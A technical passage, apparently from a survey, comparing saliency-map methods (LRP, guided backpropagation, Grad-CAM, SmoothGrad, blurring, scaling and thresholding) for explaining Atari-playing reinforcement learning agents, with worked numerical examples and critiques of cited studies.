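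The relevance in every layer adds up to the output, and computing it takes a single pass from output to input. But the z⁺ rule shows only evidence in favour of the output. If an enemy lowers the Q-value of moving left, a z⁺ map of that Q-value will not show the enemy as evidence against moving left. The relevance values are also non-negative only if the output is positive. A Pong agent that is likely to lose the next point can have a negative Q-value, which makes the relevance negative too.

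A black pixel contributes zero to every unit in the first layer, so under the z⁺ rule its relevance is zero and the gap in the wall stays dark. Sarpong and Commey explain that a common variant of LRP, LRP-ε, gives the same map as gradient times input when the network has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and sets negative activations to zero. A standard Atari network has bias terms, so there the two maps differ.

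Huber and colleagues made two changes to the method, the first to make the maps easier to read. They cite earlier findings that people prefer explanations that select a few causes, and that ordinary saliency maps are too fine-grained for people to spot what matters. In the convolutional layers, therefore, each unit passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most. In the example above, the input that contributed 4 would receive the full 3. The fully connected layers keep the z⁺ rule, and so does the last step to the pixels, where selecting one input would highlight too few pixels. The researchers tried this on dueling DQN agents in three Atari games. The drawback is that if two inputs contributed 4.0 and 3.9, the second disappears from the map, though the network relied on it almost as much.

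The second change was a rule for dueling networks, which add the state value to the advantage. Huber and colleagues split the relevance of the Q-value in proportion to these two numbers, treating negative values as zero. For example, with a state value of 15, the Seaquest average that Wang and colleagues found, and an advantage of 0.04, the advantage branch receives 0.04/15.04 of the relevance, or about 0.3%. The map then shows almost nothing but the state value. This could also happen with a gradient map, but with this rule it must happen when the state value is so much larger than the advantage. To explain why the agent went left, it is better to start the relevance from the advantage branch alone.

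LRP is still used. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses it as the main method because its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and it needs far fewer passes through the network than a perturbation method. Sharper maps are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. The study repeated its main results with gradient maps, perturbation maps and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a screen.

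### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes what happens at the units that set negative values to zero. In ordinary backpropagation, such a unit passes the gradient on if it was active in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the gradient arriving from above must be positive:

passed on = g if a > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

where a is the unit's activation and g is the gradient that reaches it. The cost is again one backward pass. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) compares the results on a photograph classifier and finds that the extra condition leaves fewer pixels with high scores and gives a slightly sharper picture.

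The sharper picture no longer depends only on what the network computes. Write r(z) for a unit that outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For brightness between 0 and 1, both of these small networks compute min(2x, 1):

- 1 − r(1 − 2x)
- r(2x) − r(2x − 1)

At x = 0.25, both networks output 0.5 and have a gradient of 2. In the first network, the gradient that reaches the unit is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and the pixel gets 0. In the second, a gradient of +1 reaches the active unit, and the pixel gets 2. The z⁺ rule has the same weakness. For a white pixel, it assigns a relevance of 1 in the second network but 0 in the first, whose whole output comes from the constant.

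An agent's guided map also omits the signals that count against the chosen action. Because guided backpropagation blocks signals after those from different branches have merged, the guided maps of the state value and the advantage, unlike their plain gradients, may not add up to the map of the Q-value.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) raises a deeper objection. It argues on theoretical grounds that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. This would explain why guided maps are easier to read than plain gradients but less sensitive to the choice of class.

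The rule may explain how this can happen. After the last blocking step, all the gradients on the first layer's units are zero or positive. The map is therefore a sum of first-layer filters, each placed where its unit was active and multiplied by its unit's gradient, so its sign is never reversed. A unit is active where the screen resembles its filter, so adding up the filters partly redraws the screen. The gradients differ between actions, but the outlines stay much the same. If the theory of Nie and colleagues holds for an Atari agent, a crisp outline around the submarine mainly shows that the submarine has edges. Researchers disagree about whether it does hold, and their dispute is about what happens to the map when random numbers replace the network's weights.

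The rule also explains why guided maps contain negative values even though the method discards negative gradients. The negative values come from negative weights in the first-layer filters, because the method does no blocking between that layer and the pixels. Rosynski and colleagues saw bands of positive, negative and again weakly positive values around objects, and the bands were stronger in better-trained agents. They compared the pattern to a Laplacian filter, a standard edge-detection tool for images, and suggested that training had produced something similar for whole objects. First-layer filters that detect edges would produce the same bands, so the pattern does not contradict Nie and colleagues.

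### Grad-CAM and its grid

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer. For each filter, the layer holds a grid of activations called a feature map. Let A(k, i, j) be the activation of filter k at row i and column j, and let Z be the number of positions in the grid. Then

c(k) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ c(k) · A(k, i, j))

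Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per filter, adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero. The user then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the screen. This requires at most one backward pass. Because the map comes from activations rather than pixel brightness, a black gap can be highlighted if some filter responds to it. But there is only one map for the whole stack of four frames, because the first layer has already mixed them.

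The last convolutional layer is the usual choice for photographs, but it is very coarse for Atari. The standard network's three convolutional layers have strides of 4, 2 and 1, so their grids measure 20 by 20, 9 by 9 and 7 by 7. When the 7 by 7 grid is enlarged to 84 by 84, each cell becomes a square 12 pixels wide, while the ball in Breakout covers only a few pixels. Each cell also depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, almost a fifth of the screen, so a cell near the paddle may be bright because of the ball, the paddle or both.

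Enlarging the grid also moves the highlights. The patch behind the leftmost cell is centred 18 pixels from the edge of the screen, but the enlarged cell is centred 6 pixels from the edge, so its highlight appears 12 pixels too far to the left. In the first layer the shift is at most about 2 pixels. *VisualBackProp* (2016) addresses the loss of resolution differently. It works back from the last layer's feature maps and increases the resolution at each layer, using activations instead of gradients.

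The averaging remains a weakness even with a finer grid, because it ignores how a feature's effect depends on its position. A dog's ear is evidence for "dog" almost anywhere in a photograph, but in Pong the right move depends on where the ball is. Suppose one filter detects the ball at any height, and its activation changes the logit of "up" by +3 when the ball is high, 0 when it is in the middle and −3 when it is low. The average is 0, so the filter gets a weight of 0 and the ball disappears from the map, however strongly it affects the agent's choice. If the effects were +3, −2 and −4, the weight would be −1. A high ball would then count as negative evidence for "up", although it raises the logit by 3, and the last step would set it to zero. If another filter that responds to empty background has a positive weight, the map will be bright everywhere except on the ball.

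Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In the example, this gives the high ball a score of 3.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The Grad-CAM map is meant to supply the region, and the guided backpropagation map the detail. The method needs two backward passes, one for each map, and can only show what both maps contain.

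### Six methods on the same agents

Rosynski and colleagues compared most of these methods on Breakout and Seaquest. Their agents were a dueling DQN, a recurrent variant of it with an attention mechanism, an A3C agent and an A3C agent with an LSTM. They tested the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and two variants of their own. G1Grad-CAM is Grad-CAM with guided gradients, and G2Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map. They compared the maps by eye and called a highlight stable if it was visible on most frames of a video, rather than one frame in four or five. They judged only what a person can make out in the maps and did not measure faithfulness.

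The plain gradient was noisy for every agent, often with the important objects mixed into the noise. Guided backpropagation was the most consistent and picked out the most objects, though it highlighted the paddle in Breakout only faintly. For the A3C agent's policy, both kinds of gradient were so small that nothing was visible until Rosynski and colleagues multiplied them by 250. A nearly certain policy would produce such small gradients if they were computed from an action's probability, because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when the input changes slightly.

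Grad-CAM worked best at the first convolutional layer, for all agents and in both games. At higher layers the highlights were less accurately placed, as expected from the coarse grid and the shift. The maps were also often inverted, with the objects dark and their surroundings bright, especially at higher layers and for poorly trained agents. Inversion ruined guided Grad-CAM, because the inverted map is zero exactly where the objects are, so multiplying by it removes them. Rosynski and colleagues found that the combined methods added nothing to the separate ones.

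Each method also missed things that another one found. In Breakout, Grad-CAM showed the paddle more clearly than guided backpropagation did, and it left a trail of the ball's earlier positions. But guided backpropagation showed the top of the wall where the ball was about to break through, and Grad-CAM did not. In Seaquest, Grad-CAM showed neither the oxygen bar nor the row of collected divers.

They had also expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish that the submarine was avoiding or aiming at, because the method starts from a particular action, but they saw no such link between the map and the action. They suspected that averaging had blurred the differences, and the formula supports this. Each filter has the same weight at every position, so two patches that produce the same activations must be equally bright. At the first layer, each activation depends on only 8 by 8 pixels. Two fish that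 look the same and are aligned the same way on the grid will therefore be equally bright, even if the submarine is shooting at one and ignoring the other.

The maps were more useful for debugging. Guided backpropagation, which can start from either branch or from a single layer, revealed the two faults in the Seaquest agent's state-value branch. In two other agents, guided gradients were strong on fish within a certain range of depths and nearly absent elsewhere. This matched the agents' behaviour, as both stayed at one depth and shot left and right. Rosynski and colleagues predicted that these agents would cope badly if the fish moved differently, but did not test this by changing the game.

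Rosynski and colleagues more boldly recommend using G1Grad-CAM to tell whether an agent is learning, up to five times sooner than is possible from its score. After 325 games, when the recurrent Seaquest agent had still chosen about three quarters of its moves at random, the map already highlighted the fish, the submarine and the number of lives. Learning became visible in the score only after about 1,500 games. However, they did not compare the map with one from an untrained network. The random first-layer filters of such a network also respond to fish on a plain background, so the highlights may have been there before the first game.

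### Grad-CAM as an explanation of actions

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, used Grad-CAM to justify single actions of A3C agents in Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest. They took the gradient of the action's logit. They also replaced Grad-CAM's last step, which sets negative values to zero, with ELU, a function that squeezes negative values into the range from −1 to 0. Rescaling the resulting map to run from 0 to 1 can make places with no evidence moderately bright.

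The researchers compared agents trained on at least 40 million frames with agents trained on 20 million (500,000 for Pong). A researcher played a game by hand, and both agents then processed the same recorded screens, so that neither agent's playing habits affected which situations came up.

In Pong, the better agent averaged a perfect 21 points, and the weaker one about 15. In several frames where the weaker agent moved up to meet the ball, its map was bright on the ball. The better agent had found a shot that won every rally, and it retreated to a corner after playing it. Its maps were often not centred on the ball. Weitkamp and colleagues think this agent mostly waits to repeat its shot. Their interpretation fits the behaviour, but they also show a Pong map that is faintly bright everywhere on the field except the ball. An inverted map looks like this, and it can come from an agent that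 depends heavily on the ball.

A dark oxygen bar on a Grad-CAM map is weak evidence that a Seaquest agent ignores its oxygen. One agent never surfaced for air, and its Grad-CAM map was dark on the oxygen bar in the screens before it died. A proposed explanation is that the agent had not connected the bar with the end of the game. But Grad-CAM also left the bar dark for Rosynski and colleagues' best Seaquest agent, which did surface and whose guided maps were bright on the bar. The first agent's repeated drowning is better evidence that it ignored its oxygen.

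The maps for BeamRider, a shooting game, also suggest that these maps don't follow the action closely. Both agents normally fired their three torpedoes at the start of a level. On 300 screens where the torpedoes were still unused, the better agent chose a torpedo-firing action 219 times. The map was bright on the torpedo display both then and when the agent chose another action. Weitkamp and colleagues tested none of these interpretations numerically and left a measure of quality to future work.

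In *Visualization of Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM* (2019), a two-page conference paper, Joo and Kim also applied Grad-CAM to A3C agents in several Atari games. According to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022), they concluded that the maps could give more insight to experts than to the public, because of the knowledge needed to interpret them.

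A follow-up, *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Grad-CAM* (Joo and Kim, 2020), used the maps to judge whether a network trained on one game could be reused for another. It concludes that the convolutional layers mostly learn to detect objects on the screen, which would account for much of what the other studies saw. If a Grad-CAM map mainly shows which objects the network detects, it will look sensible and change little with the action. One can check this for a given agent by drawing the maps for "left" and "right" on the same screen. If they are nearly identical, neither map explains why the agent chose one action over the other.

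## Smoothing the map

Plain gradients were noisy for every agent that Rosynski and colleagues examined, and researchers often smooth such maps before showing them. Three different operations go by the name of smoothing:

| Operation | What it averages | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | One pixel's derivatives over noisy copies of a screen | Noise size σ, number of copies n |
| Spatial blur | Neighbouring pixels of one finished map | Blur width s |
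| Frame averaging | One pixel's saliency in the maps of successive screens | Window W |

All three make a map look cleaner, but each can also change which object looks most important.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the speckles in gradient maps come from derivatives that fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. If derivatives are this unsteady, an average over nearby images may be more informative than the value at one exact point:

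SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇y(x + εₖ), with every entry of εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here N(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For a frame stack, the procedure is:

```
a     = action chosen on the clean stack x
total = 0
for k = 1 to n:
    noisy = x + random normal noise of size sigma   # 84 x 84 x 4
    total = total + gradient of y for action a at noisy
sg = total / n                                      # signed
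display abs(sg)                                     # absolute value last
```

The action stays the same throughout, even if another action scores higher on some of the noisy copies.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at maps of photographs. The same averaging works with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation in place of the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckles might be accurate, in which case smoothing would remove correct information.

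### The gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a different function from the one the network computes. Let y_σ(x) be the average output over all noisy versions of screen x. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that the average gradient over noisy screens equals the gradient of this average output:

E[∇y(x + ε)] = ∇y_σ(x), where y_σ(x) = E[y(x + ε)]

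The function y_σ is the network's function blurred over the space of possible inputs, which has 28,224 dimensions for a frame stack. This differs from blurring the picture. SmoothGrad measures the output's average sensitivity over noisy copies of the screen rather than its sensitivity on the actual screen.

In the one-pixel network with output min(2x, 1), the gradient for a white pixel (x = 1) is 0. It becomes 2 only when noise takes the pixel below 0.5, so SmoothGrad gives twice the probability of that happening. The probability is about 2.3% for a noise standard deviation of 0.25 and about 16% for 0.5.

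| Noise σ | White pixel (x = 1) | Black pixel (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.68 |

The white pixel contributes 1, but SmoothGrad gives it about 0.01 at a noise level of 0.2, the top of the recommended range. Even with very strong noise, the value stays below a third. SmoothGrad also keeps the black pixel bright at every noise level, although that pixel contributes nothing. It is therefore a poor substitute for integrated gradients when the aim is to measure contributions.

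The formula with E is an average over infinitely many noisy copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes this expected map from the average over a finite sample, and the two can differ greatly. For the white pixel with noise of 0.25, only about one copy in 44 has a nonzero gradient. With 50 copies, there is a 32% chance that none does, which makes the estimate exactly 0. Pixels whose influence appears in only a small fraction of noisy copies need many more than 50 copies.

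*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as the noise level σ approaches 0. More noise makes the map more stable. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues show that the difference between the maps of two screens is at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the screens, where F is the largest absolute output. Doubling σ cuts this limit to a quarter. But a stable map is not necessarily faithful, since a blank map would be perfectly stable. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) finds that smoothing makes maps less dependent on the randomness of training but can move them further from the original gradient.

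### Squared gradients and variances

Two variants process the same noisy gradients differently. The squared version averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance:

VarGrad = mean of the squared gradients − (mean gradient)²

The squared version therefore equals the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. Compare the white pixel above, at noise of 0.5, with a pixel whose gradient is 0.32 on every screen:

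| Measure | White pixel, gradient 0 or 2 | Pixel with constant gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Squared version | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| VarGrad | 0.53 | 0 |

SmoothGrad gives the two pixels the same value, the squared version gives a higher value to the one with the unsteady gradient, and VarGrad gives the steady one a value of zero. If moving the ball always changed an output at the same rate, the ball would be missing from a VarGrad map.

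Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reach the same conclusion by a general route. They expand the noisy gradients as a Taylor series, which rewrites a function near a point in terms of its derivatives there. For a single pixel, their result for SmoothGrad begins

SG(x) ≈ y′(x) + (σ²/2) · y‴(x) + …

The series for VarGrad contains only second and higher derivatives. VarGrad therefore shows how much the gradient varies among inputs close to the original screen, regardless of the gradient's size. On photographs, VarGrad's maps were particularly sparse, which might make them appealing for showing a small ball on an empty screen.

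Seo and colleagues also conclude that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of score function smooth". For a smooth function, this result and that of Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues describe the same quantity, despite seeming to contradict each other, because blurring adds the higher-order terms to the gradient. The series is less useful for a network built from straight segments. In the white-pixel example, every derivative at x = 1 is zero, so the series gives 0 at any noise level, while the true averages are 0.05 and 0.32. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are not smooth, but justify assuming smoothness by noting that networks can closely approximate smooth functions.

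### Noise on a black screen

Smilkov and colleagues, judging maps by eye, found that SmoothGrad improved them most when the object had a uniform background. This seems promising for Atari games with uniform backgrounds, though the objects in their images were much larger than a ball a few pixels wide.

In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculate the probability that noise takes a pixel outside its valid brightness range. On 1,000 photographs, with noise of 20%, this happened to 12.6% of pixel values. For a black pixel, their formula gives a probability of one half, because any negative noise makes the pixel darker than black. Clipping these negative values to zero makes them valid but brightens a black background by about 0.06 on average when the noise is 0.15.

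Noise can also create specks that look like a ball. Suppose the ball has a brightness of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and if all of them are black, the expected number that noise raises to at least 0.4 is:

| Noise σ | Specks per frame |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 27 |
| 0.20 | 160 |

Training included no screens with this noise, so the network was never trained to ignore the specks. The noise is also independent in each of the four frames, so specks appear and vanish from one frame to the next, which the network may treat as motion.

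This noise can easily hide a small ball. A first-layer filter covers 8 by 8 pixels in four frames, or 256 inputs. If all its weights equal w, a four-pixel ball of brightness 0.4 in the newest frame adds 4 × 0.4 × w = 1.6w to its output. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 changes the output by a standard deviation of 2.4w, more than the ball adds. Bricks of the same brightness that fill the patch add about 102w. Learned filters have unequal weights and may detect the ball better, but the noise still obscures small objects far more than large ones.

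Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which adds noise to each pixel in proportion to the distance between its brightness and the nearer end of the valid range. With their recommended setting, a pixel at 0.4 gets noise of about 0.18, and a black pixel gets none. On a Breakout screen, the background would stay black and only the objects would vary in brightness. This avoids creating specks that look like balls, but the gradients are then averaged only over screens with objects in the same places. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on photographs and handwritten digits, so its value for Atari agents remains to be shown.

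Smilkov and colleagues also found that training a network on noisy images made its maps clearer, especially when combined with SmoothGrad. Training an Atari agent this way would make it familiar with the noisy screens SmoothGrad uses, but it would produce a different agent, whose map could not explain the original agent.

### SmoothGrad on Breakout and Pong

The few tests on Atari agents do not show that SmoothGrad improves their saliency maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* averaged gradients over 20 noisy copies of the input, with noise of 0.1, and then took absolute values. It computed the gradients from the network's last hidden layer, so the maps show what affects the network's internal summary of the screen, not what affects a particular action.

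In Breakout, SmoothGrad and three other methods all indicated that DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks. For PPO and A2C agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. The study suggests that saliency from the ball or the score may spread into the bricks and that averaging then amplifies it. But averaging over noisy copies does not move saliency between pixels, since each pixel's value is the mean of its own derivatives. Another possible cause is that noise hides the ball more than the bricks, as in the filter example.

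The same study built a Pong game with two balls and examined 50 agents for each of the game's three versions. More than 60% of the saliency fell on the background with SmoothGrad, as it did with plain gradients and the blur-based method. Most of a Pong screen is background, so this may be no worse than an even spread, but smoothing did not solve the problem of saliency on empty areas.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) applied SmoothGrad, with 50 noisy copies of each input, to two DQN agents that played Breakout, one scoring about 38 points and the other about 380. SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient in a test that deletes the most salient pixels. Its maps mostly highlighted the empty area below the bricks, where deleting pixels changes nothing. Helmboldt attributes this to the noise, which fills that area with grey specks that the network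 may respond to.

The printed algorithm suggests two more causes. One is that it takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, so positive and negative values can't cancel. Suppose noise makes a background pixel's derivative vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 50 signed derivatives is typically within about 0.14 of zero, but the average of their absolute values is about 0.8. The pixel would look as bright as one with a steady derivative of 0.8.

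The two maps also use different gradients. The plain map uses the gradient of the chosen action's Q-value, while the SmoothGrad map uses the gradient of a loss that compares the noisy Q-values with a target. In the target, the chosen action keeps its clean Q-value and the other actions are set to zero. If this is the usual squared-error loss, the gradient depends largely on the actions the agent did not choose. The poor result is therefore a reason for caution about SmoothGrad on Breakout, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

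### Blurring the finished map

A spatial blur replaces each value S in the map with a weighted average of the values around it:

B(i, j) = Σ K(u, v) · S(i − u, j − v)

The sum runs over horizontal and vertical offsets u and v. In a Gaussian blur, the weight K(u, v) is proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2s²), and the weights add up to 1. The width s is the standard deviation in pixels. The blur doesn't use the network, so it cannot add information about the agent.

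Suppose a one-pixel ball has a saliency of 1.0 and a 10 by 10 block of bricks has a saliency of 0.2 at every pixel. After a blur with a width of 2 pixels, the ball's saliency falls to the blur's centre weight, 1/(2π × 2²), or about 0.04. In the middle of the block, the saliency stays at about 0.2 because almost all the neighbouring pixels have the same value. The ball goes from five times as bright as the bricks to about a fifth as bright. The bricks become brighter than the ball once the width exceeds about 0.9 pixels.

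The ball's saliency still adds up to 1.0 after the blur, but most of it now lies on the black pixels around the ball. Anyone who wants to know how much saliency falls on the ball should therefore measure it before blurring.

Signs also matter when blurring, because neighboring positive and negative values partly cancel. When a pixel of +1 lies directly above one of −1, as can happen along the edges of a ball, the same blur leaves no value above about 0.01. Taking absolute values before blurring leaves a peak of about 0.07.

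Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation method already includes this kind of blur. To score a location, it blurs the screen under a soft Gaussian mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so nearby locations get similar scores. This mask may be part of the reason its maps are easier to read than plain gradient maps. A fairer visual comparison would apply a similar blur to the gradient map.

### Averaging over frames

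Highlights that flicker from one screen to the next are hard to follow in a video. A moving average makes them steadier:

A(i, j, t) = (1/W) Σ |S(i, j, t − k)|, for k from 0 to W − 1

Here t counts the agent's decisions. At 15 a second, a window of 10 decisions covers two thirds of a second. This operation combines maps from separate decisions, whereas the maps for the four frames of one stack all belong to the same decision.

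With a window of 10, a ball of saliency 1 that moves to new pixels at every decision appears as ten spots of brightness 0.1, nine of them where the ball no longer is. Bricks and score digits keep their full brightness because they don't move. Bricks with a saliency of 0.2 are therefore brighter than the ball when the window is longer than 5.

| Treatment | Ball, highest value | Bricks, highest value |
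|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Blur of width 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Blur of width 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Average of 4 maps | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Average of 10 maps | 0.1 | 0.2 |

It is better to add up the saliency on each object in each map and then average these totals. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this over 50 inputs. The ball in the example then keeps its total of 1.0 wherever it moves.

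Some of the flicker may come from how the maps are scaled rather than from the gradients. Rosynski and colleagues found that highlights flashed more strongly when they scaled each frame's map separately, and that scaling over the whole video gave smoother transitions. Scaling over the whole video is worth trying before averaging maps across frames because it doesn't blur the ball's position. Averaging can also hide brief but important events, such as the moment in Enduro when a car suddenly makes steering important.

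### Choosing settings and checking a finding

Researchers should start with the unsmoothed, signed map and keep it for measurements. For SmoothGrad on a black screen, noise of 0.05 or 0.1 is a more cautious choice than 0.2. If the agent's preferred action changes on many of the noisy copies, the noise is too strong, because the averaged map largely describes situations in which the agent would do something else. Checking this needs no extra runs, since the network already computes its outputs for each copy.

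The number of copies can be chosen by making two maps of the same screen with different random noise. If the maps differ in which object is brighter, more copies are needed. Zhou and colleagues found that maps of a photograph stopped changing much at around 50 to 70 copies, but the white-pixel example shows that some pixels need more. On Helmboldt's desktop computer, a map with 50 copies took less than a twenty-fourth of a second, so using a few hundred copies is practical for single screens.

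The width of a spatial blur should be well below the size of the smallest object of interest. If that object is a ball one or two pixels wide, the map should not be blurred, except in a copy made only for display. The caption of any smoothed map should give the noise, number of copies, blur width and window, and state when the absolute values were taken.

A finding should be precise enough to check under other settings. For example, "the advantage map has a higher mean saliency per pixel on the ball than on the bricks" can be tested, while "the agent watches the ball" is too vague. Even without smoothing, the result can depend on the measure. In the blur example, the ball has the higher value per pixel, but the bricks have a total of 20 against the ball's 1.

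The researcher can then repeat the measurement on the same recorded screens with noise of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, blur widths of 0, 1 and 2, and moving-average windows of 1, 4 and 10. These 36 combinations require only four sets of gradients, because the blur and the moving average can reuse stored maps. If the ball has higher saliency than the bricks only without blur, the result may reflect the ball's small size. If this happens only with noise of 0.1 or more, the researcher should report it as a finding about noisy screens. A claim about a training method also requires testing several agents trained from different random starts, because smoothing can hide differences between them.

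## Scaling, thresholding and grouping pixels into objects

A gradient map is an array of numbers. To turn it into a coloured overlay, someone has to decide how brightly to show each number, which numbers to hide and how to combine the result with the game screen. None of these steps uses the network, but they can determine whether a viewer of a Breakout map notices the ball, the paddle or the bricks.

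Take the following absolute gradients for one 84 by 84 frame. The other 6,022 pixels are zero.

| Object | Pixels | Saliency per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 0.9 |
| Paddle | 30 | 0.3 |
| Bricks | 1,000 | 0.02 |

### Scaling per frame or over the whole video

Gradients have no fixed range, so the display code must convert them to a brightness between 0 and 1. It can divide each map by its own largest value or divide all the maps in a video by the largest value in the video:

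per frame: D(i, j, t) = |S(i, j, t)| / (maximum of |S| over the pixels at decision t)

whole video: D(i, j, t) = |S(i, j, t)| / (maximum of |S| over all pixels and all decisions)

On a later screen, where the next move hardly matters, every value in the example might be a hundred times smaller. Per-frame scaling would give the ball a brightness of 1 on both screens, so the two maps would look identical. Whole-video scaling would give it a brightness of 1 on the first screen and 0.01 on the second, which looks black.

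Per-frame scaling shows which parts of a screen the output is most sensitive to, and whole-video scaling also shows which screens it is sensitive to at all. Per-frame scaling divides each map by its own maximum, so a highlight can dim suddenly when a pixel elsewhere becomes the new maximum. This may be why Rosynski and colleagues saw more flicker with per-frame scaling than with whole-video scaling.

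Rosynski and colleagues add that whole-video scaling helps identify states the agent has rarely visited, because the gradients there are weaker. But gradients can also be weak because the output has levelled off or the policy is nearly certain, so a dark map alone doesn't show that a state is unfamiliar.

The same choice arises when a state-value map and an advantage map appear side by side. Separate scales hide which gradients are larger, while a shared scale may leave one map black. Printing the largest raw value beside each map avoids the problem.

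Signed maps need a scale that keeps zero at zero. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, divided each map by its largest absolute value, so all values lay between −1 and 1. Rescaling a map so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 1 would move the zero point. If the values ran from −0.2 to 0.8, pixels with zero saliency would get a brightness of 0.2.

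### Clipping outliers

A few extreme pixels can make the rest of a map too dark to see. Smilkov and colleagues found this in saliency maps of photographs and capped the values at the 99th percentile, because some maps came out almost entirely black without the cap. Scaling all the maps in a video together makes the problem worse, since one extreme pixel in one frame darkens every map.

On an Atari screen, capping saliency at the 99th percentile can erase the differences that matter. In the example, only 34 pixels, about 0.5% of the frame, have a saliency above 0.02, so the 99th percentile is 0.02. Clipping at that value makes the ball, the paddle and the bricks equally bright. Even with a cap at the 99.9th percentile, which is 0.3, the ball is no brighter than the paddle.

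*Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clips values below the 80th percentile to a lower bound and values above the 99th to an upper bound. In the example the 80th percentile is 0, so this would turn all the objects into white silhouettes on a black background.

Gamma correction makes weak values visible by raising each scaled value to a power, and it keeps the pixels in the same order of brightness. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a power of 0.5 for some of their plots. The ball, paddle and bricks have brightnesses of 1, 0.33 and 0.02 after scaling by the maximum, and this power changes them to 1, 0.58 and 0.15. Brightness is then no longer proportional to the gradient, so the caption should state the power.

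### Choosing a threshold

A threshold hides all the pixels below some level. The level can be a fixed value, a fraction of the map's maximum or whatever value leaves the top k per cent of pixels visible. Another option is to keep the smallest set of pixels that accounts for a given fraction of the total saliency. The example looks different under each rule:

| Rule | Ball pixels | Paddle pixels | Brick pixels |
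|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1 | 4 | 30 | 0 |
| At least half the maximum (0.45) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1% (71 pixels) | 4 | 30 | 37 |
| 90% of total saliency | 4 | 30 | 837 |

A cut at half the maximum leaves only the ball's four pixels visible, so the agent seems to depend on the ball alone, but those pixels hold only 11% of the total saliency. A cut that keeps the top 1% of pixels includes 37 brick pixels, but all 1,000 brick pixels have the same value, so the choice of 37 is arbitrary. Sorting code often breaks ties by position, so the 37 could form a strip at one end of the wall that looks like a target. Exact ties are rare in real maps, but tiny differences due to noise can have the same effect.

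A fixed cut shows where, and on which screens, the sensitivity exceeds a given level. On the later screen, where every value is a hundred times smaller, a cut at 0.1 correctly leaves nothing. A cut at half the maximum finds the pixels comparable to the strongest one on that screen, even if that pixel is weak. The top 1% always covers the same area, which is useful for comparing where two maps have their highlights, but it shows 71 pixels even if the map is pure noise. The 90% rule shows how widely the saliency is spread.

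The order of operations also matters. After per-frame scaling, a threshold of 0.5 is half of each frame's maximum, whereas after whole-video scaling it is the same unscaled value in every frame. Blurring before thresholding can remove the ball in Breakout and leave the bricks.

The shape-recognition study *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) scales its SmoothGrad maps to between 0 and 1 and thresholds them into a black-and-white mask, but also shows the maps without the mask. Showing both versions is good practice for Atari maps, since readers can then see what the threshold removed.

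### Laying the map over the screen

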